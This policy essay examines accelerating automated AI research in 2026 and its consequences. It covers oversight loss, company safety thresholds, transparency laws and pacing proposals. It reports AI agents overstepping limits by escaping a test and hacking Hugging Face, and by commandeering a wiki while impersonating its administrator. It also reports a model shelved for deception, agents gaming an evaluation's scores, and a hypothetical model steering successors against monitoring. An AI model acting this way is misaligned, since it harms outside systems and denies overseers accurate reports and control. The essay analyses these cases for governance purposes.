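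Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the claim, taken literally, means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR still agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind.

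The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October is an average from Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Comparing it with the fourfold figure from March is risky because the questions and the voters differed, but the rise probably shows that staff found the newer model much more useful.

### From more output to faster progress

Even an accurate estimate of output would not show how much faster the models improve. Researchers usually test their most promising ideas first, so the extra experiments AI makes possible tend to be less valuable. Suppose a team used to test ten ideas a month, each with a 10% chance of success, and now also tests thirty weaker ones, each with a 2% chance. It runs four times as many experiments, but the expected number of successes a month rises only from 1 to 1.6.

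The parts of the job that AI doesn't speed up also limit the gain, as Amdahl's law implies. If AI cuts the time to set up an experiment from two days to an afternoon, researchers may still have to wait a week for chips to run it.

Cotra worked backwards from a doubled pace of progress to the help that AI must be giving. Running the same reasoning forwards shows how quickly a large personal gain shrinks:

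1. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March. If they overestimated their speed as much as the developers in METR's first trial, the true gain was about 2.7.
2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and this compute has grown no faster than usual, new methods arrive faster by the square root of 2.7, or about 1.6 times.
3. If better methods normally bring half of all progress and larger training runs bring the other half, the overall pace rises to (1 + 1.6)/2, or 1.3 times its former level.

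The same steps reduce October's twelvefold gain to about 1.9. Without the correction for overestimation, they give 1.5 for March and 2.2 for October. These results are surprisingly close to METR's assessment, but this is partly luck. The correction is based on other people who used much weaker tools, and the equal weights are guesses. The calculation also counts only AI's contribution, whereas METR's 1.9 includes every cause.

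Tadepalli's objection that compute for experiments may have grown faster than usual applies to this calculation too. Anthropic must know roughly how fast that compute grew, and publishing a growth rate would reveal much less to competitors than describing the methods the experiments tested.

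## How automated research could weaken human control, and the companies' own rules

Toner and colleagues expect automation to reduce both human oversight of AI research and the time people have to respond to its results. Both effects would make faster research more worrying. Earlier writers had described both dangers, and the workshop discussion supported their concerns.

### How oversight could fail

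People would lose oversight in stages:

1. AI systems do more of the research, so people do less of it themselves.
2. The systems leave fewer records that people can follow, and faster work leaves less time to read them.
3. The company finds it harder to spot faults in its models and to prevent the harm they cause.
4. A system with an unwanted goal uses its role in research to pursue that goal, for example by influencing how the company trains the next model.

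Toner and colleagues call the last stage more speculative. The unwanted goal could arise by accident during training, or an attacker could plant it. It could then spread in the same way as a grading model's bias toward long answers. Suppose a model that grades training answers gives slightly higher scores to those that advise against monitoring AI agents. The next model would acquire the same bias and then grade training data for the one after it. People might never notice, because each score would look reasonable by itself.

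The early stages are already visible at Anthropic, where engineers merge about eight times as much code a day as in 2024 and human review has become the bottleneck. Suppose a team can read 100 changes a day, and its output rises from 100 changes a day to 800. It can now read only one in eight, so a single harmful change has an 87.5% chance of going unread. If there are ten harmful changes, there is a 74% chance that someone reads at least one, but that person still has to recognise the harm. An automated reviewer can read everything, but if it is a version of the model that wrote the code, it may miss the same problems.

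Anthropic acknowledges this danger in its prospectus for investors, warning that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its own work (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

While developing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

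Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how much depends on judging a model correctly. The company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. If they did have it, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Claude also reviewed this assessment, which may help find mistakes, but a misaligned model would have a reason to overlook some of them.

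Two events at OpenAI tested human control more directly. In the first, AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) argues that the incident exposed deep flaws in AI companies' cybersecurity and in the regulation of AI. The incident shows that a leading company could fail to contain its agents even during a test. The agents may have broken out simply to complete the task they were given, so the incident doesn't show that they had any lasting goal of their own.

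The second event was more encouraging, because OpenAI's tests found a problem and its managers acted on the results. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. But OpenAI had unintentionally trained a model with these faults, and cancelling a public release does not by itself stop employees from using a model internally.

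METR reported in October that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps. Together, these cases are much stronger evidence for the first three stages than for the fourth. Deceiving a tester or breaking into a computer is alarming, but to shape its successors, a model would have to influence training in a lasting way and keep people from correcting the result.

### Less time to respond

Faster progress gives researchers, executives, governments and the public less time to notice a new ability, understand it and act. Toner and colleagues mention cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as more gradual effects on jobs and on people's relationships with AI.

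Suppose a model shows early signs of a dangerous ability, and the full ability will arrive after another 10 points of progress on Anthropic's capability index. That would take eight months at the company's former pace of about 15 points a year, but only about four at its recent pace of 29. A safeguard that takes six months to build would be ready two months before the full ability at the former pace, but about two months after it at the recent pace.

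AI can shorten those six months too. Agents can look for security holes or test a model's behaviour, and Anthropic's Claude agents have already done useful safety research. But agents can't make a parliament vote sooner or get thousands of businesses to install an update. After its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that it would have to speed up its safety measures to keep risks low.

Even the company with the best data can notice an acceleration late. Anthropic warned in the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October 2026, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, according to Zinner, the company added that it had previously failed to identify one in time.

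Outside reviewers may take longer. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. If Anthropic were progressing at twice its former pace, it would have made more progress in that time than it used to make in seven months.

### Why companies keep going

Toner and colleagues expect competition to make companies automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. A company that has people check every important experiment gets its next model later than a rival that checks less, and the rival can use its new model to start on the one after that. If research gains compound, a small delay now could become a large disadvantage.

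Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, similarly argues against pausing alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic had earlier promised to stop training beyond a certain threshold unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

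Competitive pressure also appears in Anthropic's prospectus for investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement and a warning that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. On his reading, Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

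OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company does not always put competition first. But OpenAI gave up fairly little, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The decision is weak evidence of whether a company would hold back for a year while its rivals caught up.

### Strategic surprise

Toner and colleagues fear that research inside AI companies could accelerate enormously with few visible effects. Outsiders would then discover the result only when the new systems began to act in the world, which the report calls "strategic surprise". A government that had planned for the models on sale might face models several generations ahead. The company would also have gained a great deal of power over everyone without access to its best models.

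The workshop participants broadly agreed that automated research could weaken human control and that this possibility is worth preparing for. They disagreed widely about how likely it is and how it ranks among other harms AI might cause. Toner and colleagues quote a warning that losing control of autonomous AI could end in human extinction, but do not present it as the workshop's forecast.

In 2026 the secrecy was incomplete. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed in August that it had a more capable model than Claude Mythos 5, previously the most capable it had disclosed. In early November, the public also learned that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. A government that followed these disclosures would have known about the acceleration, but the abilities that came after could still have surprised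 it because METR had to leave so much out.

Anthropic was late to recognize an earlier acceleration, which suggests that an acceleration can surprise managers even if nobody deliberately conceals it. They may learn of it from a benchmark trend, after the research that produced it has ended.

### Whether people still set the goals

Sceptics can reply that even when agents write large amounts of code under instructions, people remain in charge because they choose the research goals and judge the results. OpenAI's figures support this, since planning makes up only a tiny part of what its agents produce. The Amdahl and expanding pie models also predict that people will stay closely involved.

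This is a good reason not to treat a high share of AI-written code as proof that people have lost control, but it gives less assurance that they can see how an agent reached its result. People also set the goal in Epoch AI's InnovationEval, but the agents inflated their scores without properly disclosing how. The researchers discovered this by examining the runs closely, which is much easier with two agents than with thousands.

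Human direction also doesn't guarantee more time to prepare, since research can be very fast even in the expanding pie model. Researchers could choose every goal themselves and still produce a dangerous ability before anyone outside was ready for it.

### Models that never go on sale

Companies usually publish a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, when they release the model. This timing suits the risk of customer misuse, which can't begin before release, much better than the risks of automated research, since a model can start writing its successor's code on the first day employees use it. A rule that applies only at release also never covers a model that the company uses internally but doesn't sell.

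Anthropic notes in its policy that internal tools can be less restricted than its products, and that the risk of AI sabotage is for now probably greatest inside major AI companies. A model there might be able to interfere with its successor's training or with the evidence about its safety.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report also covers unreleased models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models, including any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, the company has to publish an analysis within 30 days.

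The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the model poses these greater risks, not when employees first use it. Suppose a company fully automates its research on 1 January. The public hears by the end of the month if the company recognises this at once, but if interpreting the data takes until March, the announcement may not come until April. The systems can do three months of research in the meantime. The deadline does not require the company to stop using the model while it writes the analysis.

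### How Anthropic's threshold works

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research that can be met in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below the level of its human engineers, and Zinner reports that the company did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to meeting this test either.

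The other way is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, for which three things have to be true:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
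- Continuing the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy gives an example of doubling the pace of progress. In a normal year, a company might use three times as much compute and make its methods three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean achieving two years' growth, or 81-fold, in one year. If compute still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three normal years of progress in methods, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

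In METR's October assessment, Anthropic came very close to meeting these conditions. The pace had almost doubled, mostly because of AI, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead. The policy doesn't require AI alone to double the pace, so the contribution of other causes may not matter. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though this was a personal view and not METR's.

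In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing pace would not meet its test of pace, even if progress would be much slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which a steady pace gives less reason to expect. But if the easy ideas ran out and human-led progress fell by half, AI could take over enough research to keep the overall pace constant. People might then understand far less of the work, yet the test of pace would not be met. The other test would be met only once AI could replace the entire research staff. An earlier version of the policy had a separate threshold for automating entry-level AI research, which might have given warning sooner.

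### What happens when the threshold is met

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system that records all critical AI development and uses AI to search the records for threats from both employees and AI systems. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its attempts to defeat its own safeguards, and publish risk reports with outside review. These plans directly address the loss of oversight, though the monitoring itself relies on AI.

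Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the whole industry. It says each developer should make a strong argument that neither its own chief executive nor even the best-resourced attackers could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model has no dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard on its own.

Anthropic does promise to delay development in some circumstances. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume when it no longer has a significant lead. Such evidence seems hard to get, because OpenAI is also openly trying to automate research and neither company can see all of the other's models. Anthropic also promises that if every relevant competitor has strong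 safety measures, it will delay until its own at least match them, so a single competitor without them could release it from this second promise.

### From "very low" risk to a threshold met

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. But its own tests had since suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could.

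METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a substantial acceleration before full automation. This omission is serious because people could lose time to respond long before AI replaced every researcher. Anthropic did address acceleration in its August report, where it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then.

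In its November review, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning, which models can cross while they are still too limited, or too well controlled, to cause a disaster. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

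Meanwhile, Anthropic was revising its prospectus. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though this was uncertain. On 10 November it filed another version of the prospectus, in which it announced that it had met the threshold.

The last two statements are compatible because Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements arrive late, but it makes the decision harder to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected and when. METR had to leave forecasts of future models' performance out of its published assessment.

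It is also unclear which obligations now apply. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic has met the threshold as a company but has not named a model that does, so on a literal reading the requirement might not apply yet. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further.

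### How independent the reviews are

Anthropic has voluntarily sought outside reviews, but on varying terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may write more cautiously.

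The formal process in Anthropic's policy gives reviewers more freedom. They must not reveal confidential information, but Anthropic cannot otherwise restrict what they publish. They also have to judge whether Anthropic's redactions are reasonable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request such a review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and argues that it should next time.

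GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the risk reports make the company more transparent, which it welcomes, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It argues that a company should admit its limits rather than maintain commitments it won't follow, but warns that competitors could copy the weaker commitments without the reports. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its threshold, so a reviewer can embarrass the company but can't overrule it.

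### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI set out two thresholds for AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the lower one, called High, if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds similar, though helping with well-specified research is not quite the same as being a good all-round engineer.

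The upper threshold, Critical, concerns full automation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, has separate thresholds for accelerating research and for automating it. The three companies' main tests compare as follows:

| Company | Ability that meets the threshold | Pace that meets the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replacing all its research scientists and engineers | 2 times | The fastest sustained pace without significant AI help |
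| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research scientist | 5 times, for several months | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Replacing any Google team that works on improving AI | About 2 times | 2020–2024 |

OpenAI illustrates the fivefold pace with an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3 taking four weeks instead of about twenty. If AI tripled a company's pace for a year, the company would make three years of its former progress in one. That would meet Google DeepMind's test and probably Anthropic's, but would still fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold pace. OpenAI's lower threshold might cover this case, but it measures how much AI helps researchers rather than how much time everyone else has to respond.

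In its 2025 framework, OpenAI required safeguards before deploying a model that reached its High threshold. For models that reached the upper threshold, Critical, it also required safeguards during development, and it committed to halt further development until it had specified adequate ones. But it kept the option of relaxing its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Anthropic's promises to delay also depend on what its rivals do.

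Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its research thresholds, because such models can be dangerous before release, a period that rules tied to public launch don't cover. As at Anthropic, though, the protection depends on the company recognising in time that a model has reached a threshold.

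## What governments could require or prepare

A company that writes its own safety rules also decides whether it has reached the thresholds in them. Governments could take over part of that job, but they would first need to know what is happening inside the companies. Of the options for governments, transparency interested the workshop participants most, and *When AI Builds AI* discusses it in the most detail.

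### Why voluntary disclosure is patchy

Some useful figures take work to collect. A company gets coding scores as a by-product of building a model, but it can't compare experiments designed by AI with those designed by people unless somebody labels each experiment by who designed it. Other figures are sensitive, because how a company uses its models in research may give it an advantage over competitors. Companies also have a reason to pick figures that attract investors.

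That last reason became more important in 2026. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's pace two weeks before the company's shares began trading. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) mentions the planned share sale right after discussing the assessment, and describes METR as independent but closely tied to the industry it monitors. This doesn't show that METR was wrong, but news that the pace of progress has doubled both warns regulators and appeals to investors, so it's hard to tell why a company allowed its publication.

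### Detail for governments, summaries for the public

Toner and colleagues suggest that disclosure could have two tiers, with detailed, sensitive information going to the government and more general reports to the public. For example, a company might tell an agency every month how much compute its experiments used and how many of them AI had designed. Once a year, it might tell the public that the total had roughly tripled.

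The US government already has ways to obtain such information. Companies can share it voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that works with industry on testing AI. If they refuse, the government could try to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's role in national defence, or Congress could create new powers.

Having two tiers protects trade secrets, but the agency needs people who can interpret the data. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) made 23 recommendations on automated AI research. Saif Khan, who helped draft the CSET report, was among the contributors. IFP recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and that CAISI place staff inside the companies to follow major research projects and internal deployments.

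The public would also have to trust the government's judgement. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but did not publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). If both the companies' data and the government's criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell whether an official has good reason to call a model safe.

IFP generally prefers public disclosure. It argues that most frontier companies in the US and China probably know the general technical facts already, and that companies used to publish them. In 2020, for example, OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail. IFP also thinks the public's interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial secrecy.

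Even so, IFP does not want the law to require these figures. It would limit mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents describing how a model should behave. For everything else, it would rely on industry bodies and on employees pressing their managers to publish. That seems optimistic, because companies probably stopped publishing such details when the information became commercially valuable, and it is worth more now.

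### Whistleblowers

Employees may know things that no required report would cover. Most whistleblower protections apply to people who report illegal conduct, but automating AI research is legal. An engineer might discover that agents had been running a company's most important experiments for a month without anyone reading the results. Without specific protection, the company might be free to fire the engineer for reporting this.

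California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) can protect employees who report an activity they reasonably believe creates a catastrophic danger, even if the activity is legal. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities or dangers to public safety, public health or national security.

Toner and colleagues expect whistleblower protections to help especially in extreme scenarios. But a company that had automated nearly all its research would have few employees who understood the work well enough to notice a problem. Whistleblowers are more likely to help earlier, while many people still work on the research, although a catastrophic danger is harder to demonstrate at that stage.

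### Whether mandates would make companies say less

Some workshop participants with government experience praised the companies' willingness to share information informally. Strict legal requirements could discourage this by giving lawyers more say. An engineer who used to answer an official's question over the phone might have to refer it to the legal department.

Requirements can also become outdated. If a law passed in January 2026 had required companies to report their scores on SWE-bench Verified, those scores would have been nearly useless by February, when OpenAI said the test had lost its value. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest softer methods where possible, such as informal requests and invited testimony. The participants disagreed about how much disclosure to require.

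AI companies voluntarily disclosed a good deal in 2026. Anthropic published the share of its research that Claude leads and let METR study its pace of progress, and OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss. A law written in January probably would not have required all of these disclosures.

The companies still controlled what outsiders could see. Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence and, according to a Financial Times report cited in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, withheld its latest model from Britain's AISI. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks, and impersonated its administrator. Techdirt writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did.

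The objection to mandates is much stronger for measurements than for incidents. Companies like to publish impressive measurements, and the most useful ones change from year to year. But companies have little reason to publicise a failure of control, and a report of what happened, when and with which model does not become outdated. A government could require incident reports and keep asking informally for most other information. If it also wanted to make some indicators compulsory, the law could let an agency update the list of indicators.

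### What the laws cover

In January Toner and colleagues found that the first laws on frontier AI did little to reveal how far companies had automated their research. This remains true of the two main state laws, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework that also covers models used only internally, but IFP notes that neither requires any disclosure specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

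The European Union has the AI Act and a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but Toner and colleagues warned that the Act might not apply to a model that a company uses internally outside the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, so most of the relevant research could fall outside the Act.

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after both had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue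 that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web. The investigations could show how far the Act applies before a model's release.

In the US Congress, IFP points to three bills that deal with internal use:

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | Strengthen protection for employees who report dangers as well as illegal conduct |
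| AI Incident Reporting Act | June 2026 | Require reports about certain internal models, including some that can speed up or automate AI research |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Make companies explain publicly how they review risks before internal use, send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of those risks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to the subject of the CSET report, but its wording may leave a large gap. It covers an internal model that has shown it can materially speed up or automate AI research "when unprompted". Employees normally tell a model what to research, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover an agent that automated a whole project on instruction.

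If Congress does not pass these bills before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, but a new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Building defences early

Toner and colleagues also recommend considering measures that make society more resilient, such as better defences against cyberattacks, emergency plans for a sudden jump in AI capabilities and preparation for upheaval in the labour market. These would be useful even if automated research stalled, so a government can adopt them without first deciding which experts are right.

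IFP has more specific proposals. One project would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents classes of errors that attackers exploit. Another, a three-year national effort, would use AI to find and repair weaknesses in open-source software before attackers find them.

IFP estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months, so they would double about seven times during the three-year project, a roughly 150-fold increase. The defenders' AI would improve too, but hospitals and power companies would still have to install every fix. Resilience therefore requires permanent funding.

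Biological attacks are harder to prepare for. IFP argues that attackers mainly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and laboratories, which AI can't supply as quickly. It recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling respirators and spending $80 million a year on a system that detects new pathogens early, partly by testing wastewater. These measures have to start years before an attack to be of much use.

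Britain has already acted in response to cyberattacks. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there were more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The latest budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

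### Controlling chips

If AI does most of the research, an organisation with more compute can run more automated researchers, or run them faster. Toner and colleagues point out that this would be true even if new methods greatly reduced the compute each researcher needs, because the organisation with the most chips could still run the most copies. The chip supply chain would become a crucial strategic resource, and the US and its allies could use export controls to slow their competitors' automated research.

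The size of this advantage would depend on how well automated researchers work in parallel. If one country has five times as many chips as another, it can run five times as many copies of the same system. If research progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, that country's software would improve a little over twice as fast, which would still give it a considerable lead after a year or two.

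IFP wants to tighten export controls on chips and on the machines that make them so that the US has more time to manage the risks. The controls don't make the leading companies any more careful, so the extra time will help only if the government and the companies use it for safety, and competition gives each company a reason to use it to get further ahead. The controls may also make China less willing to cooperate on safety, although IFP hopes they would give the US more leverage in negotiations.

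### Watching companies abroad

Disclosure laws can't reach a company in another jurisdiction, so Toner and colleagues suggest that the US and its allies consider using their intelligence services. IFP proposes a unit devoted to Chinese technology, staffed by several American agencies. It would watch for signs that Chinese AI development was becoming dangerous, and for breaches of export controls and promises about managing risk. The agencies would also help American companies protect their models from foreign spies.

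Large data centres are fairly easy to find from satellite images, heat and records of chip sales. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are answering customers' questions or running thousands of automated researchers. An agency might therefore estimate a rival's capabilities well but only poorly estimate how the rival was using them.

A government that underestimates a rival's progress would be unprepared, while one that overestimates it might relax its own safety rules. Even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026.

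### Whether open-weight models are falling behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best ones have stayed fairly close in capability to the best closed models. Toner and colleagues warn that if gains from automated research compound inside a few companies, the models those companies use internally could become far more capable than anything the public can download. Policies that assume little difference between open and closed models might then stop working.

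Most measurements from 2026 don't show the gap between open-weight and closed models widening. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI reported a cyber gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on a broad set of benchmarks.

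These figures compare open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, so they do not refute the warning. If a company's staff get a model three months before its customers do, open-weight models that trail the public version by three months are six months behind the internal version.

A lead measured in months can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. At Anthropic's recent pace, a three-month lead is about as large on its capability index as a six-month lead used to be. It is less clear whether this applies to the whole industry, since METR found a smaller acceleration when it included other companies.

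Keeping models internal for longer could also widen the gap, because outsiders can't distil a model they have no access to. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one, and IFP wants the US government to help companies stop rivals from doing this without permission.

The US government restricted the deployment of Claude Mythos because of its cyber capabilities. In August, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy an equally capable model widely by the end of 2026. If IFP is right, the restriction will have delayed wide deployment of a model this capable by only months.

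### From watching companies to slowing them down

Toner and colleagues do not suggest slowing AI research in the US. Of their options, only export controls are meant to slow anyone, and those target competitors. In 2026, slowing the leading companies themselves became a central question.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that people worried about safety had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He called these measures "not enough" but said they had seemed like all that was possible.

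In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei had become convinced of this partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. On 30 November Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

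On the same day, the British government called for an international agreement, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Information and checks | Slowing development |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and colleagues, January | Options for disclosure to governments and the public | Only competitors, through chip controls |
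| Employees' letter, July | – | Tools for pacing through international cooperation |
| IFP, August | Voluntary indicators; compulsory reports on risks and incidents | Moving resources away from dangerous research after it crosses a threshold |
| GovAI, September | Auditors inside companies; compulsory indicators | A limit on capability growth; an option to shut down experiments |
| Amodei, November | Compulsory risk assessments; outside audits; evaluators inside companies | A waiting period; government power to block training |
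| British government, November | Openness about risks; incident reports; independent checks | No specific measure |

GovAI's proposal has support from inside the industry. Its coauthors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

### What "pacing" would involve

IFP found that the employees' letter did not justify its main claims in any detail. IFP also considered "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies, and proposed a more exact meaning. Experts would first identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move researchers and compute to other work, such as helping more customers use existing AI, making automated research safer or strengthening society's defences.

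For example, if a company had 40,000 chips running automated research, it might move 25,000 of them to customers and safety work. It would keep earning money from those chips, so it would lose less than if it had to switch them off. IFP thinks AI could still progress much faster under this policy than it does today.

But the extra revenue could pay for more chips and a larger research effort later. Safety and capability work also overlap, since a method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably also makes them better researchers. Setting the thresholds is the hardest part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to set such thresholds, notes that experts have not agreed on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

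IFP wants CAISI to start drafting guidelines now with companies and outside experts, without deciding whether to use them. The guidelines would specify how much human oversight different kinds of automated research need and how to reassign staff and compute in an emergency. The main benefit would probably be the planning itself, because a government that had never discussed these questions might respond to a crisis with a much cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

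### Checking that rivals slow down too

A company or country has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Governments could rely on intrusive inspections or shut down whole data centres, but neither side is likely to accept that readily. IFP therefore devotes six of its 23 recommendations to verification, technology that lets one side check how another uses its chips without learning its secrets.

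One method records a data centre's power use, which can show roughly what kind of work the chips are doing. In another, a trusted AI system inspects confidential files and reports only whether the company has kept the agreement. The system's memory is then wiped. A third method builds the checks into the chips.

Spot checks are the easiest to quantify. An automatic system reruns a random sample of a data centre's jobs and compares the results with what the operator reported. If 2% of the jobs break the rules, checking 200 jobs at random has about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. But spot checks can't find undeclared data centres, so an international agreement would still need intelligence agencies to look for them.

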